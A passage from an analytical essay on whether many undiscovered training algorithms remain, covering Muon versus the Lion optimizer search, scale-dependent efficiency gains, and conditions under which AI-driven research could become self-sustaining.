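Yet Muon, released the following year, beat AdamW in independent tests on small language models, while Lion roughly matched AdamW. Besides Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, Cunningham and Shetty list Arcee's 400-billion-weight Trinity among the models trained with Muon, and PyTorch now includes Muon as a standard optimizer. Muon needed no new hardware or mathematics, and Shampoo, an earlier matrix method, dates from 2018. People could therefore have found a better optimizer while the Lion search was running, and the limits of the search space are enough to explain why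 the search missed it.

The proxy tasks are a less likely reason that Lion's search missed Muon. Muon's lead is largest on small models, so Lion's small proxy tasks might well have favoured it, although they included an image model and nobody has published a test of Muon on them. It is unclear whether the search method was strong enough. Muon's key step takes several matrix products in the right order, repeated five times, and half-finished versions might have scored worse than AdamW, so evolution that changes one line at a time could easily have missed it even with matrix multiplication available. OPTScientist, which added matrix operations, reports an optimizer that beats Muon, but its language models could draw on published work about Muon.

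Muon proves that the Lion search could not measure how many good optimizers exist, but one success doesn't show how many others lie outside the search space. Muon gets attention because it worked, while many other human proposals from the same years did little better than a tuned AdamW. Muon's measured gain also shrank as models grew.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A proxy task is reliable if an improvement helps a large model about as much as it helps a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this is true of the main advances in language models. For each advance, they define a function f(C) such that the new method needs only C / f(C) of computation to match what the old method does with C. Small tests are a good guide to the gain at larger scales if f is constant, but they understate it if f grows with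 C.

One study started from an estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In its experiments, a small transformer was trained with well-known improvements removed one at a time: newer activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, brings the total to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

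They then trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this widening gap to the training budgets of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
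| All the changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Together | About 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate.

The second row is the clearest case of a good idea being missed because the tests were small. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the earlier rule's error partly to the small models used to derive it. The two rules perform about the same at the sizes OpenAI tested and diverge only at larger ones, so a search on small models would not have shown which was better.

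A small search would have shown the transformer's advantage, because it was already well ahead at the smallest sizes. The gains from the parts that most automated searches have covered didn't depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same trend for a modern transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017, and the choice between Adam and plain gradient descent seemed to matter equally at all sizes. Gains that appear only at large scale are therefore a weaker explanation for the small yields of searches for activation functions and optimizers than for those of searches that could change how a model grows. Gundlach and colleagues also say some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale, but they don't name one.

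The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from tiny models. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gains when they vary the difference between the two trends by 25% either way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, concluded that scale-dependent progress was negligible. But it fitted curves to published models, and newer models nearly always used more computation, so it could hardly separate the effects of date and scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that the transformer's lead grows with scale, though they don't establish exactly how much.

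A decade of smooth efficiency gains is poor evidence of a steady supply of new ideas, because the gains can come from one or two old ideas that help more as training budgets grow. For example, mixture-of-experts transformers seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM as budgets grow, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

### Evidence for a large stock and for a small one

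The best argument that many algorithms remain undiscovered is that people and agents have searched only part of the space. Muon lay outside the space covered by the largest optimizer search. The speedrun record kept falling after several groups had run agents on the contest. Opus 4.8 improved a program in which Opus 4.1 had found no improvements.

People may also have neglected whole regions because they had no reason to look there. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

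C = min(A, T)·T

With T at 10, improving A from 4 to 10 raises C from 40 to 100, and further improvement doesn't help until there is more compute. In that case, better algorithms would soon stop helping a developer whose compute was fixed. But the pattern in the data could also have arisen because developers had more compute every year and looked for algorithms that could use it. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

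The speedrun gives this second reading some support, because it is a contest in small-scale training. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much discovery has accelerated, cites an estimate that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. That is far more than the 76-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale over a longer period. The comparison is rough, because much of the speedrun's gain comes from code that runs faster on the same chips, while Gundlach and colleagues count only arithmetic operations.

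The known gains give two reasons to think that undiscovered algorithms would add little in total. First, two changes produced most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and most of the others each improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. Second, the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of the tested changes predicts a factor of 21.7, nearly three times what they achieved together. The combined gain from 100 undiscovered ideas may therefore be much smaller than measuring each one separately would suggest.

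Public discoveries also show little sign that language models have found many improvements. METR collected seven long series of optimization results and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace. The reported yearly speed-ups for Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems, were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025. An AI system set a new record in a contest to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, cutting the time by 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

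Security research has had much larger yields. The developers of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the internet, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, of which 18 were confirmed AI discoveries. When there were many vulnerabilities that language models could find, and people paid for the search, the count rose within months. The lack of a similar rise in optimization records is therefore some evidence that current models can't find many improvements to these particular programs.

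Small yields are much weaker evidence about AI training. METR thinks it plausible that AI companies are finding efficiencies faster and keeping them secret. Outsiders may also be at a disadvantage, since Anthropic has limited how much its Fable 5 model will help with requests aimed at developing leading language models. And companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities, so budget may explain part of the contrast.

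### Self-sustaining progress

The size of the stock of undiscovered algorithms matters most for whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining when it keeps accelerating without more researchers or compute.

1. Better algorithms make training more efficient. An increase by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
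2. The better model raises the effective amount of research by a proportion ρ for every point.
3. More research produces better algorithms. The return r is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Progress sustains itself if a round produces a larger gain than the one that started it:

r × ρ × 6.5 > 1

The stock of ideas enters through r, which falls as improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, one more point on the index would then have to raise research effort by 15%. They estimate that a point has recently raised it by about 9%, based on reports from Anthropic engineers that Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. They consider the fourfold claim very likely too high.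 By this calculation the loop is too weak, though they expect it to strengthen.

The value of r strongly affects the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly progress, and the table below shows the result of using each one in the same condition, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures | r | ρ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 0.42 |
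| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the value they use | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 10 times | All of training, including post-training | 2.10 | 0.07 |

With the highest estimate of r, a ρ of 0.09 would be enough for self-sustaining progress, but with the lowest, ρ would have to be more than four times as large. Self-sustaining progress means progress on fixed compute, so if gains depend on growing compute, the lower estimates are closer to the relevant ones. The highest estimate is also doubtful because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

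Even a loop that passes the test can stop producing gains if AI improves only some parts of training, because the other parts soon use most of the compute. If two parts each use half the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, and no further improvement to that part can bring the total below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, as in making models faster to run, and less in designing architectures, where a test can require a large training run.

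Cunningham and Shetty reach a related condition from the apple tree. In that version of the model, each generation of agents can reach higher in proportion to the ideas found so far. Progress then sustains itself if

β × d > 1

where β is how much extra reach each new idea gives the next generation, and d is how densely ideas are packed just above the agents' current reach. Their condition omits the ideas that people have already picked at that height. Including them, by differentiating the model's own equations, gives β × d × (1 − h) > 1, where h is the share that people have taken. With β at 2 and d at 1, agents alone would keep climbing a fresh tree, but they would stall on one where people had already found 60% of the ideas, because 2 × 1 × 0.4 is only 0.8. A large stock far above the agents' reach would not restart them.
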